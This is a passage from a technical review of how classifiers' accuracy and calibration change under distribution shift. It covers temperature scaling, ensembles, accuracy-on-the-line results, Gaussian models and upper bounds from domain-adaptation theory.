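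When models are trained differently, though, the more accurate one may be less confident on average. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, and the Vision Transformer that Hekler and colleagues tested had 81.8% and 3.8%. If ConvNeXt was underconfident throughout, its mean confidence was 76.8%, which is lower than the Vision Transformer's. The Vision Transformer's was at least 78.0%, since the gap between mean confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE. Temperature scaling cut the ECEs to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the Vision Transformer. ConvNeXt's mean confidence must then have been at least 84.6% and the Vision Transformer's at most 83.9%, so the more accurate model was also more confident. Calibrating on ID data can therefore make the average version hold on ID data, but a shift can undo this.

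Under medium cloud, for example, the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 40.0%, against 24.1% for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Nearly all the encoders were overconfident, so the gap between mean confidence and accuracy was roughly 16 points larger for the satellite group. Averaged over all the distortions, that group was also slightly less accurate. Comparing mean confidences would therefore tend to favour the satellite group for no good reason, as it favoured the wrong model on Landcover.

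*Beyond Accuracy* suggests a mechanism for this difference. Distortion changed the satellite group's features less, with an average similarity between clean and distorted features of about 0.82, compared with 0.61 for the other group. But the satellite group's features lost just as much information about the right answer. Because the last layer still receives features similar to clean ones, its confidence would fall little. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Panopticon encoder had a similarity of 0.79 and was the least overconfident of all. The groups also differed in architecture and size, and the evidence is only correlational.

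Calibration can also differ between equally accurate models. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* evaluates 420 classifiers, including models that were trained with five loss functions and had similar accuracy. Two of the techniques used, label smoothing and entropy regularisation, discourage extreme probabilities during training. On Living-17 and Entity-30, models trained with both had about half the OOD ECE of models trained in the ordinary way. After recalibration on held-out data, no loss function gave consistently better calibration than another. Most of the results are averages over several network designs, so they do not show whether individual models kept their calibration ranking.

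### Corrections fitted on familiar data

Evidence on the scale version of relative calibration is indirect because most large studies report ECE with and without a correction fitted on ID data, not the scale factor each model would need after the shift.

Such corrections can make calibration worse. For EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 1.8 points at the second-strongest level of distortion and by 3.4 points at the strongest. Hekler and colleagues found the same with more flexible corrections. EVA is underconfident on ID data, so temperature scaling makes it more confident and removes underconfidence that would have offset some of the overconfidence that the shift causes. For the older ResNet and Vision Transformer, the corrections still helped on both natural shifts. On the satellite images under medium cloud, a temperature fitted on clean data raised the ECE of the group pretrained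 on ordinary photographs from 24.1% to 25.1%.

A correction that raises one model's ECE may still help an ensemble. Suppose an underconfident model has a scale factor of 1.5 on ID data, an overconfident one has a factor of 0.5, and a shift multiplies these factors by 0.6 and 0.5 respectively. Without correction, the factors after the shift are 0.9 and 0.25. Calibrating both models on ID data first sets their factors to 1, so after the shift they are 0.6 and 0.5. The first model is then less calibrated than it would be without correction, but the ratio between the two factors falls from 3.6 to 1.2. In the two-signal model with independent noise, a ratio of 1.2 is always close enough for the ensemble to beat both members. A rise in one model's ECE therefore does not show that relative calibration got worse. Something similar may have happened on DomainNet, where ID calibration raised the robust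 model's OOD calibration error but also raised the ensemble's accuracy.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied how well calibration corrections carry over between tasks for language models acting as judges, which give the probability that another model's answer is correct. They fitted corrections in one domain and applied them in another, testing 1,176 transfers across 13 judges and eight domains, including mathematics, code and reading comprehension. The table covers the 448 transfers in their main experiment. Platt scaling adjusts the log-odds with a scale factor and an offset.

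| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Transfers where the score got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, fitted in the old domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling, fitted in the old domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 labelled cases from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

A scale factor alone carried over to new domains better than a scale factor with an offset. One likely reason is that the offset reflects how often answers are right in the old domain, and that rate may differ in the new one. The benefit also depended on the judge. For four stronger judges, Platt scaling fitted on another domain made the Brier score worse in 55% of transfers.

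The difference in the share of correct answers between the two domains was a weak predictor of such failures. In the main experiment, its correlation with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.55). When another model supplied the answers, the correlation fell to 0.09.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that a judge's average confidence and accuracy do not determine its calibration error. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a probability of 25% and the other half 75%. In one new domain, these probabilities are right. In another, the answers given 25% are correct 75% of the time, and vice versa. The mean probability is 50% and half the answers are correct in both domains, but the calibration error is zero in the first and 50 points in the second, where the judge's scale factor is −1. Equal overconfidence gaps therefore do not imply equal scale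 factors.

This audit tests whether one judge's correction carries over to another domain, not whether two judges need the same correction in the same domain. Each domain had only 40 questions, so the result for each transfer is noisy.

### The calibration of ensembles

In most of these measurements, ensembles are better calibrated under shift than their members. Ovadia and colleagues found that a single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated than the original, so the ensemble's greater size alone does not explain the improvement in their experiments. A more likely reason is that averaging lowers confidence, which helps when a shift has made the members overconfident.

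The same effect could explain why temperature scaling before averaging gave better OOD calibration than scaling afterwards in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. An average of calibrated members is underconfident, which offsets some of the overconfidence under shift, but fitting a temperature after averaging removes that underconfidence.

The researchers also added a small number of unrelated images, photographs of textures, to the data used for calibration. This improved OOD calibration for single models on all eight tasks but often made it worse for ensembles. The reason may be that the extra images and the averaging both lower confidence, and together lower it too much. This explanation remains untested because the study's two measures, ECE and the Brier score, don't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

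Ensembling does not always improve calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* averaged five last layers trained on the same fixed encoder. With the Prithvi encoder, this lowered ECE by 2.6 points under medium cloud but raised it by 2.7 points under the heaviest cloud. The five members received the same distorted features, so they probably shared most of their errors.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

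None of these studies directly tests the case-by-case version of relative calibration. At most, they measure how well a model's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones. On clean satellite images, discarding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the rest. As distortion increased, this gain shrank to about zero because the models were often confidently wrong. In such conditions, an ensemble that follows the more confident model has little information about which model is right.

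Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, compared language models' accuracy with how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The main test was AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in English with translations into 16 African languages. Grimbly measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Across seven models, AUROC averaged 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Over 287 combinations of model and language, AUROC rose with accuracy along roughly one curve, by about 0.06 for every ten percentage points of accuracy. More accurate models thus tend to have more informative confidence, although the points on the curve come from different questions as well as different models.

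The ECE results were less consistent. On all questions, ECE was 19 points higher in the African languages than in English. Grimbly then kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy in English fell to the level in the African languages. ECE was then 9 points lower in the African languages than in English, because the models answered many hard English questions confidently and wrongly. Since the difference reversed once accuracy was equal, differences in ECE between models of unequal accuracy may reflect difficulty more than how the models express confidence.

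Recalibrating each model in each language cut the African ECE from 43% to about 5% but left AUROC unchanged, as does any correction that keeps a model's answers in the same order of confidence. For the same reason, AUROC can't settle the case-by-case version. Multiplying one model's logits by three on a two-class task changes neither its answers nor its AUROC, but it makes that model the more confident one in many more disagreements. An ensemble depends on how the two models' confidences compare on the same input, and these studies report results for each model separately. However, Grimbly released every model's confidence and correctness on each question, which is enough to count how often the more confident of two models is right when only one of them is.

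## Straight-line relations between ID and OOD accuracy

Accuracy often changes much more regularly under a shift than calibration does. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted the OOD accuracy of many models against their ID accuracy and found that the points often fall close to a straight line. Several theories explain such lines, but none determines how confident the models will be, because a model's confidence can change without changing any of its answers. The simplest theory does, however, come close to predicting when two models will need the same scale factor.

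### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each on ID and OOD data. The table gives R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

| Training data | OOD test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the same dataset | 0.997 | 1,060 |
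| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 0.991 | 949 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam | Cameras in other places | 0.881 | 66 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Training on other data sometimes moved it off the line. The iWildCam models in the table were pretrained on ImageNet, and models without that pretraining followed a different line. When Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 without training them on CIFAR-10, they also followed a different line, with a smaller gap between ID and OOD accuracy. Researchers call a model effectively robust if its OOD accuracy is higher than its ID accuracy would predict.

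If one model is more accurate on ID data and another is more accurate on OOD data, they cannot lie on the same rising line. For example, fine-tuned CLIP is more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but 25 points less accurate on ImageNet-R. Kumar and colleagues combined pairs of standard and robust models to overcome such trade-offs. Since the models in each pair don't share a line, a theory of the line describes at most one of them.

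### The probit transform

The relation between ID and OOD accuracy is closest to a straight line after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability a. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2.

Suppose the line passes through the origin with a slope of 0.7. A model with 84.1% ID accuracy (a probit of 1) has an OOD probit of 0.7, which is an accuracy of 75.8%. A model with 97.7% ID accuracy (a probit of 2) has an OOD probit of 1.4, which is an accuracy of 91.9%. Between these two models, ID accuracy rises by 13.6 points and OOD accuracy by 16.1. A third model with 99.9% ID accuracy (a probit of 3) would reach 98.2% OOD, which is 6.3 points more than the second model for 2.1 points of ID accuracy. The three models lie on a line when we plot probits but on a curve when we plot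 plain accuracies.

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) compares plots of plain accuracies and probits for 66 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2. The largest distance from the fitted line is 4.4 points with plain accuracies and 1 point with probits. A line with a single bend fits the plain accuracies almost as well as a straight line fits the probits, so the good probit fit does not prove that anything in the data is normally distributed.

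### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues found no precise linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy on Camelyon17, a tissue-image dataset whose OOD images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a downward trend inside this scatter. They took ten networks pretrained with different random seeds and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. They also trained sets of last layers with a penalty that pushed the members of each set to rely on different features. For nearly all the networks, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, at least beyond some point. When they pooled the ten networks and kept only the models trained for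 ten passes without the penalty, the trend disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. The choice of models therefore partly determines whether a line appears. They also found downward trends, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

Their explanation is that a spurious feature can improve predictions on ID data and worsen them on OOD data. They prove this for linear regression when the feature's relation to the label changes enough. The two-signal model behaves the same way. When the spurious signal falls to a fifth of its strength, the robust model goes from less accurate than the standard model and the ensemble to more accurate than both.

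Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, add a second cause, memorising wrong labels. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which region was a spurious feature. When the labels were correct, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. When many labels were random, the correlation became negative among networks that had fitted every training label but stayed positive among those that had not.

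Sanyal and colleagues also prove a bound for linear classifiers, assuming that a few signal features determine the label and that the shift moves only the other, "nuisance" features. A classifier that memorises wrong labels gives some weight to many nuisance features. If the shift moves each of these slightly against the classifier's weights, the small effects add up while their random variation averages out. Suppose each nuisance feature has a weight of 1, the average shift is 0.5 with a random variation of about 1, and no input's score exceeds 4. Among inputs that the classifier had assigned to the positive class, the bound then guarantees an error rate of at least 5% with 10 such features and more than 99.9% with 100. More data can make this worse, because a larger dataset with the same rate of label noise contains more wrong labels to memorise.

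Newer tests still find a positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which applies gradually increasing changes to images, found this correlation and also found that larger models lost less accuracy. Among DeiT3 models, however, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.36 after removing the effect of ID accuracy, so size added no robustness beyond what came with higher ID accuracy. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) also removes the effect of in-domain performance before comparing language models' results on different OOD test sets, because models that do better in-domain tend to do better elsewhere too.

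### Similar models make a line

An early report of the line, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), explains it with a mixture of easy and hard images. In an invented example, a model with accuracy a on easy images has accuracy 2a − 1 on hard ones, and 10% of the ID images and 30% of the OOD images are hard. The model's accuracy is then 1.1a − 0.1 ID and 1.3a − 0.3 OOD, so each extra point of ID accuracy comes with about 1.18 (1.3/1.1) extra points of OOD accuracy. The mixture does not explain why accuracy on hard images should follow accuracy on easy ones.

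Mania and Sra give a more general argument with two assumptions. First, the probability that a less accurate model is right and a more accurate one is wrong is at most a small number ζ. Second, for any three models, the shift can change the probability of each pattern of right and wrong answers only within fixed limits, except for the patterns in which all three are right or all three are wrong.

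If three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% and ζ is zero, they differ on only two groups of inputs, each 10% of the data: those that only the weakest model gets wrong, and those that only the best model gets right. If the shift changes the size of each group by at most a fifth, the OOD accuracies of neighbouring models differ by 8 to 12 points. The middle model is therefore at most 2 points from the line through the other two. Inputs that the models all get right or all get wrong don't affect this distance, because a change in their share moves all three points up or down together.

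Neither assumption is enough alone. Without a limit on the shift, the three accuracies could become 50%, 90% and 90%, with the middle model 20 points off the line. With that limit but independent errors between models, a shift no larger than the measured one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 could produce accuracies of 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, with the middle model 16 points off.

For every pair of the 66 ImageNet models, the probability that the less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong was below 9%. For about three quarters of the pairs, it was below 5%. With ζ at 5% and the measured size of the shift, the theory guarantees a line within 4.2 points of three models with 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy. Mania and Sra do not explain why the models are so similar.

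The similarity between models that produces the line also limits how much an ensemble can gain. On a two-class task, averaging two models can improve on the better one only where the better one is wrong and the weaker one is right, so the gain in accuracy is at most ζ. Kumar and colleagues assume nearly the opposite in their propositions, where the models' outputs are independent given the class.

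### Exact lines in high-dimensional regression

In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) prove an exact linear relation without assuming that models are similar. They study a two-layer network in which the first layer's weights are random and only the second layer is trained. The inputs are normally distributed, the target is a linear function of the input plus noise, and the shift changes only the covariance of the inputs. The numbers of training examples, input dimensions and random features grow in proportion to one another.

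Suppose the network has more features than training examples and no regularisation (no penalty on large weights). On either distribution, its expected squared error then has the form:

error = constant + (factor for the distribution) × (factor for the number of features)

The factor for the number of features is the same on both distributions, so eliminating it gives OOD error as a linear function of ID error. The slope is the ratio of the two distribution factors. It is at least one for "hard" shifts, roughly those that add variation in directions where the training inputs varied little. The linear relation is only approximate with regularisation, and it clearly fails when there are fewer features than examples. The theorem concerns squared error rather than accuracy, and it compares networks that differ only in their number of features.

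Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, study the same networks but measure disagreement, the mean squared difference between two networks' predictions. They were trying to explain the finding in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) that when the accuracies of neural networks lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree also lie on a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. Researchers can therefore use agreement to estimate OOD accuracy without labels. Lee and colleagues prove that disagreement can follow a line with the same slope as the error, but that the intercept can differ. Whether a line appears depends on what the two networks share. One appears when they have the same training data and different random weights.

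This result implies that averaging two networks in this setting lowers the error on both distributions but gives no effective robustness. The squared error of the averaged prediction is the mean of the two networks' squared errors minus a quarter of the squared difference between their predictions. With infinitely many features, two networks trained on the same data make the same predictions, so their disagreement is zero on both distributions and the line for disagreement passes through the origin. Subtracting a quarter of the disagreement from the error therefore moves the ensemble along the line for single networks.

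### What a Gaussian model leaves free

Miller and colleagues explain the line for accuracy with a simpler model. It has two equally common classes, +1 and −1. An input x of class y is the mean y × μ plus independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in each of its d coordinates. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of the score θ·x. The shift multiplies the mean by α, adds a vector of length β in a random direction to it, and multiplies the noise by γ.

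For inputs of class +1, the score has mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The classifier is right when the score is positive, so:

probit of ID accuracy = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

After the shift, the mean of the score is close to α × θ·μ and its standard deviation is γσ‖θ‖. The random vector contributes little, because in many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ. Hence:

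probit of OOD accuracy ≈ (α/γ) × probit of ID accuracy

The slope α/γ does not depend on θ, so the same line applies to all linear classifiers. With 100,000 dimensions, β = 0.5 and σ = γ = 1, a classifier's distance from the line is at most 0.0043 on the probit scale with 95% probability.

The argument assumes that the shift changes the noise equally in all directions and that the shift's direction is random and independent of the classifiers. Miller and colleagues tested the first assumption by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in all directions and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the images. This fits a version of the model in which the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The two-signal model violates the second assumption because its shift weakens the signal that the standard model uses.

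Suppose the score is the classifier's log-odds for class +1. Tripling θ triples the log-odds but leaves both accuracies unchanged, because ‖θ‖ also triples. Temperature scaling likewise leaves accuracy unchanged for any classifier with any number of classes, because it multiplies all the logits by the same positive constant. So a theorem that concerns only accuracies, or only which answers are right, cannot determine calibration. It also cannot determine an ensemble's accuracy, because rescaling one member can change the ensemble's answers.

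Calibrating on ID data removes this freedom before the shift. In the Gaussian model, the correct log-odds for a score are the score times 2θ·μ/(σ²‖θ‖²), and this multiplier is the classifier's scale factor. The shift multiplies θ·μ by α and σ² by γ², so it multiplies the scale factor by α/γ². After ID calibration, every linear classifier has the same scale factor, α/γ², on the new data, so the scale version of relative calibration holds in this model. Kumar and colleagues had to assume it.

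The accuracy line does not identify this common factor. The table shows four shifts with the same slope of 0.8, for a classifier with 93.3% ID accuracy that is calibrated on ID data.

| α | γ | Scale factor α/γ² | OOD accuracy | OOD mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.64 | 88.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 88.5% | 82.2% |

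The classifier loses the same accuracy in every row, but it ends up overconfident in the first two, calibrated in the third and underconfident in the last.

Other uses of a model's outputs may not follow accuracy either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested OOD detection methods, many of which use the logits, on 56 models. Averaged over the methods, detection improved with ID accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of an ordinary ResNet-50, and got worse at higher accuracies.

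### Deep ensembles follow the same trends

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several neural networks, usually of the same design but trained from different random starting points. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that such ensembles generally did no better on OOD data than single models with the same ID performance. They tested well over a hundred CIFAR-10 models, about 80 ImageNet models and several hundred ensembles made from them. For example, four ResNet-18 networks together reached 94.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 86.1% on CIFAR-10.1, a re-creation of that dataset, while one larger network reached 94.3% and 86.3%.

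Abe and colleagues found the same overlap between ensembles and single models for log loss, Brier score and a calibration error that squares the error in each bin, averages over the bins and takes the square root. How well ID performance predicts OOD performance differs greatly between these measures, as the R² values for single models and ensembles together show:

| Measure | CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 |
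|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.85 | 0.995 |
| Log loss | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Brier score | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Calibration error | 0.79 | 0.11 |

On ImageNet, ID calibration error barely predicts OOD calibration error, partly because the models split into two groups by design. For ordinary ECE, Abe and colleagues found no clear trend on any of the datasets, though on CIFAR-10.1 the ensembles had somewhat lower ECE than expected from their ID values. The Brier score shows a strong trend, but it includes resolution as well as calibration, so the trend is not evidence about calibration. On ImageNet, the trend must come mostly from resolution.

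The Gaussian model predicts the result for accuracy. Adding the logits of two linear classifiers gives another linear classifier, with weights θ₁ + θ₂, on the same line. Combining models can then raise OOD accuracy only as much as the gain in ID accuracy implies. Abe and colleagues also combined networks of different designs and again found no effective robustness, but they chose members with similar ID accuracy and did not pair standard with robust models. Kumar and colleagues tested such pairs, which outperformed pairs of standard models by a much larger margin on OOD data than on ID data. The robust member, which is not on the standard models' line, accounts for most of that gain.

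### What a joint theory would have to add

A theory of both accuracy and confidence has to describe the models' scores, not just their answers. The Gaussian model does this, but it gives every classifier the same α and γ. Suppose instead that the shift multiplies the mean of each model's score by its own α and the spread by its own γ. After ID calibration:

scale factor = α/γ² = (slope of the model's accuracy line) / γ

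Two models on the same accuracy line then share a scale factor only if the shift changes the spread of their scores in the same proportion. The theories above give no reason to expect this when the models are of different kinds.

The theory also has to describe how the two models' scores vary together after the shift. Each row of the table is a pair of two-class models whose logits are added. Every model is calibrated on ID data, where its accuracy is 93.3%, and has 88.5% accuracy on OOD data.

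| γ of the two models | Correlation of their noise on OOD data | Ensemble's OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 95.5% |
| 1.25 and 0.5 | 0 | 94.1% |
| 1 and 1 | 0.9 | 89.1% |

All six models would fall at the same point on a plot of ID against OOD accuracy. The ensemble loses 1.4 points here to unequal scale factors and 6.4 to correlated errors. For models as similar as those that form a line, a joint theory may therefore have to explain the overlap between errors before it explains relative calibration.

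## Upper bounds on error and calibration under shift

Exact accuracy lines and shared scale factors follow from very specific assumptions, such as normally distributed inputs. Learning theory also has results that hold for almost any data, but these usually give only an upper bound on the error on new data.

### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

The best-known bound of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider two-class classifiers from a fixed class, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features, and prove that every classifier in the class satisfies:

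OOD error ≤ ID error + distance between the distributions + error of the best joint classifier

The distance is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the two disagree on ID data and how often they disagree on OOD data. The best joint classifier is the one with the lowest sum of ID and OOD errors, and its error in the formula is that sum. If the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped in the OOD data while the pictures stay the same, the distance is zero, but every classifier's ID and OOD errors sum to 100%, so the bound is at least 100%.

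The proof starts from the fact that a classifier is wrong on an OOD input only if the best joint classifier is also wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is higher on OOD data than on ID data by at most the distance. On ID data, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their ID errors. For example, if a classifier has an ID error of 5%, the best joint classifier has errors of 2% ID and 4% OOD, and the distance is 10 points, then the classifier's OOD error is at most 4 + 10 + 5 + 2 = 21%.

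Without OOD labels, only the ID error is easy to estimate. Estimating the error of the best joint classifier requires OOD labels, and Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough of them would not need to adapt an ID classifier. Estimating the distance requires only unlabelled inputs, but finding the worst pair is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues instead train a classifier to tell ID inputs from OOD ones. If it gets 20% of each wrong, the estimated distance is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. This estimate can be too low, so an upper bound computed from it may not be valid.

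The bound also tends to be very loose. Ben-David and colleagues tested a related version on Amazon reviews, training classifiers mostly on reviews of other products to tell positive clothing reviews from negative ones. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above 1/2, the error rate of a random guess. The bound was still informative about trends, since training on products at a greater estimated distance from clothing led to higher test errors.

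The full bound adds a term for the error in estimating the distance from a finite sample, which Ben-David and colleagues left out of this test. With their 1,600 features and 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each product type, this term is about 9, well above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 100 million reviews of each type.

### A shared bound for accuracy and calibration

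Ben-David and colleagues bound how often a classifier is wrong, whatever its confidence. Oh, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, adapt the argument to cover calibration as well. For a two-class model that outputs the probability of class 1, their Theorem 3.1 gives two inequalities with the same right-hand side:

OOD calibration error ≤ B

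OOD Brier score + OOD sharpness − 1 ≤ B

where B = ID calibration error + d/σ + error of the best joint predictor + sampling allowance

Calibration error here is the mean squared distance between the model's probabilities and those of a calibrated reference predictor. Sharpness is the average of c², where c is the frequency of class 1 among inputs that receive the same probability. The number of features is d. The symbol σ denotes the smallest singular value of the features' covariance matrix after each feature is rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. This is the variance in the direction where the rescaled features vary least, so it is small when some features nearly duplicate others.

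The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The shift is a covariate shift.
- Each feature on its own has the same distribution in ID and OOD data (matching marginals), so only the relations between features change.
- Every pair of features has a joint normal distribution.
- The model's output is a sum of functions that each depend on a single feature.

Oh and colleagues argue that the last assumption suits a linear layer on top of a large network. However, such a layer adds up contributions to the logit, and the probability is no longer a sum after the softmax function.

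The sharpness term prevents the inequality with the Brier score from limiting the classification error. Suppose the two classes are equally common. A perfect predictor has a Brier score of 0 and a sharpness of 0.5, while a constant prediction of 50% gives 0.25 for both. The left-hand side is −0.5 in either case, so no value of B can distinguish the two predictors. By Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, the left-hand side equals the mean squared calibration error minus the frequency of class 0. Turning the inequality into a limit on the Brier score would require knowing the OOD sharpness, which depends on OOD labels.

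### The size of the bound

The term d/σ makes B too large to be useful. Each rescaled feature has variance 1, so the diagonal of the covariance matrix sums to d. The d singular values have the same sum, so the smallest, σ, is at most 1 and d/σ is at least d. With two features whose correlation is 0.5, the singular values are 1.5 and 0.5, and d/σ is 4. With 512 features, d/σ is at least 512.

The calibration error on the left cannot exceed 1, because it is an average squared difference between probabilities. Both inequalities therefore hold for every model and every shift, whether or not the assumptions are true. In their appendix, Oh and colleagues concede that the bound "seems quite loose" and attribute this to the large number of features in modern models. But d/σ equals 1 even with a single feature, so the number of features is not the underlying cause.

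The problem comes from a step in the proof that replaces a difference with a ratio. In *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, Dong and Ma (2023) showed, under assumptions they call stylized, that the mean squared difference between two predictors is at most d/σ times as large on OOD data as on ID data. Oh and colleagues need to bound the change in this quantity, and they use the ratio as the bound. If the quantity rises from 0.01 to 0.03, the change is 0.02 but the ratio is 3. The bound is valid when the ratio is at least 1, but it is uninformative.

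Dong and Ma's result allows multiplying by the ratio d/σ, which would be more informative. If d/σ is 512 and two predictors have a mean squared difference of 0.0001 on ID data, their mean squared difference on OOD data is at most 0.0512.

Oh and colleagues also list conditions under which their bound would be exact. One is that the OOD error equals e²/(e − 1), where e is the ID error. This is negative for any e between 0 and 1, so no model can meet the condition.

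Another step wrongly assumes that squared errors obey the triangle inequality, as the error rates used by Ben-David and colleagues do. The squared distance from 0 to 1 is 1, but the squared distances from 0 to ½ and from ½ to 1 sum to only ½. The final theorem is still true, but only because its right-hand side is so large.

### What the experiments support

The theorem's underlying idea, that varied features and good ID calibration help on OOD data, could still be useful. Oh and colleagues first tested it on synthetic data with 1,000 normally distributed features. Among the 111 small networks they trained, those with a larger σ and a lower ID calibration error tended to have lower OOD errors.

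This is evidence for a correlation but not for the inequality, because the researchers standardised both quantities before averaging them, which removes their size. The σ values they report, from 2.1 to 6.6, exceed the theorem's maximum of 1, so these values must come from a differently scaled matrix. The shift also changed the means of 400 input features, so the inputs violate the assumption of matching marginals.

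Oh and colleagues then developed CaRot, a method for fine-tuning CLIP that adds a penalty to make the image features overlap less, which should raise σ. To improve calibration, it also uses self-distillation, in which the model learns partly from a running average of its earlier versions. The table compares CaRot with four other methods of fine-tuning on ImageNet. OOD values are averages over five shifted test sets, and the last column shows the effect of a temperature fitted on ImageNet.

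| Method | ID ECE | OOD accuracy | OOD ECE | OOD ECE, temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8.8% | 57.5% | 21.9% | 12.6% |
| FLYP (trains on image–text pairs) | 6.4% | 59.4% | 18.4% | 12.2% |
| LP-FT (linear probe first) | 5.1% | 59.9% | 14.7% | 9.8% |
| Lipsum-FT (image–text penalty) | 3.8% | 61.0% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| CaRot | 4.7% | 62.6% | 7.9% | 9.3% |

CaRot had the best OOD accuracy and the lowest OOD ECE of the five. CLIP without fine-tuning had an even lower OOD ECE (7.4%), but its ID ECE was 5.7% and its OOD accuracy was only 58.4%.

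Most of CaRot's gain came from self-distillation, which on its own raised OOD accuracy by 2.9 points and cut OOD ECE by 10.6 points. Adding the penalty meant to raise σ improved accuracy by another 0.3 points but slightly increased ECE. The penalty helped more when Oh and colleagues added it alone to ordinary fine-tuning, raising accuracy by 1.6 points.

The last column is relevant to relative calibration. Temperature scaling worsened the OOD calibration of Lipsum-FT and CaRot but reduced the range of the five OOD ECEs from 14 points to about 3. ID calibration had a similar effect on the DomainNet pair of Kumar and colleagues. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so this is only indirect evidence that the models' scale factors also became more similar.

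### Why upper bounds do not rank models

Even a much tighter upper bound would not show which of two models is better. Suppose a theorem guarantees that model A's OOD error is at most 0.30 and model B's is at most 0.40. Both of these cases are possible:

| | A's error | B's error | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | A |
| Case 2 | 0.28 | 0.12 | B |

To conclude that A is better, we would need a lower bound above 0.30 on B's error, or a bound on the difference between the two errors.

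The argument of Ben-David and colleagues also gives a lower bound on OOD error, because it still holds when the two distributions are swapped. A classifier's OOD error therefore differs from its ID error by at most the distance between the distributions plus the error of the best joint classifier. If that sum is 0.10, a model with an ID error of 0.05 has an OOD error of at most 0.15, and a model with an ID error of 0.30 has an OOD error of at least 0.20, so the first model still has the lower OOD error. If the second model's ID error is instead 0.20, its OOD error could be as low as 0.10, and the bounds don't determine which model has the lower OOD error.

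This method gives every classifier in the class the same allowance for shift, so it can only reproduce the ID ranking. It cannot predict that a robust model will overtake a standard one under shift, as zero-shot CLIP overtakes fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet-R.

Predicting such a reversal takes stronger assumptions. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) assumes that linear causal relations generate the data and that the shift adds a term to certain variables. Under large shifts, models that use different sets of features then split into a stable group, whose error does not change, and an unstable group, whose error is large. The guarantees weaken if the causal relations or the shifted variables are unknown, and they concern error rather than confidence.

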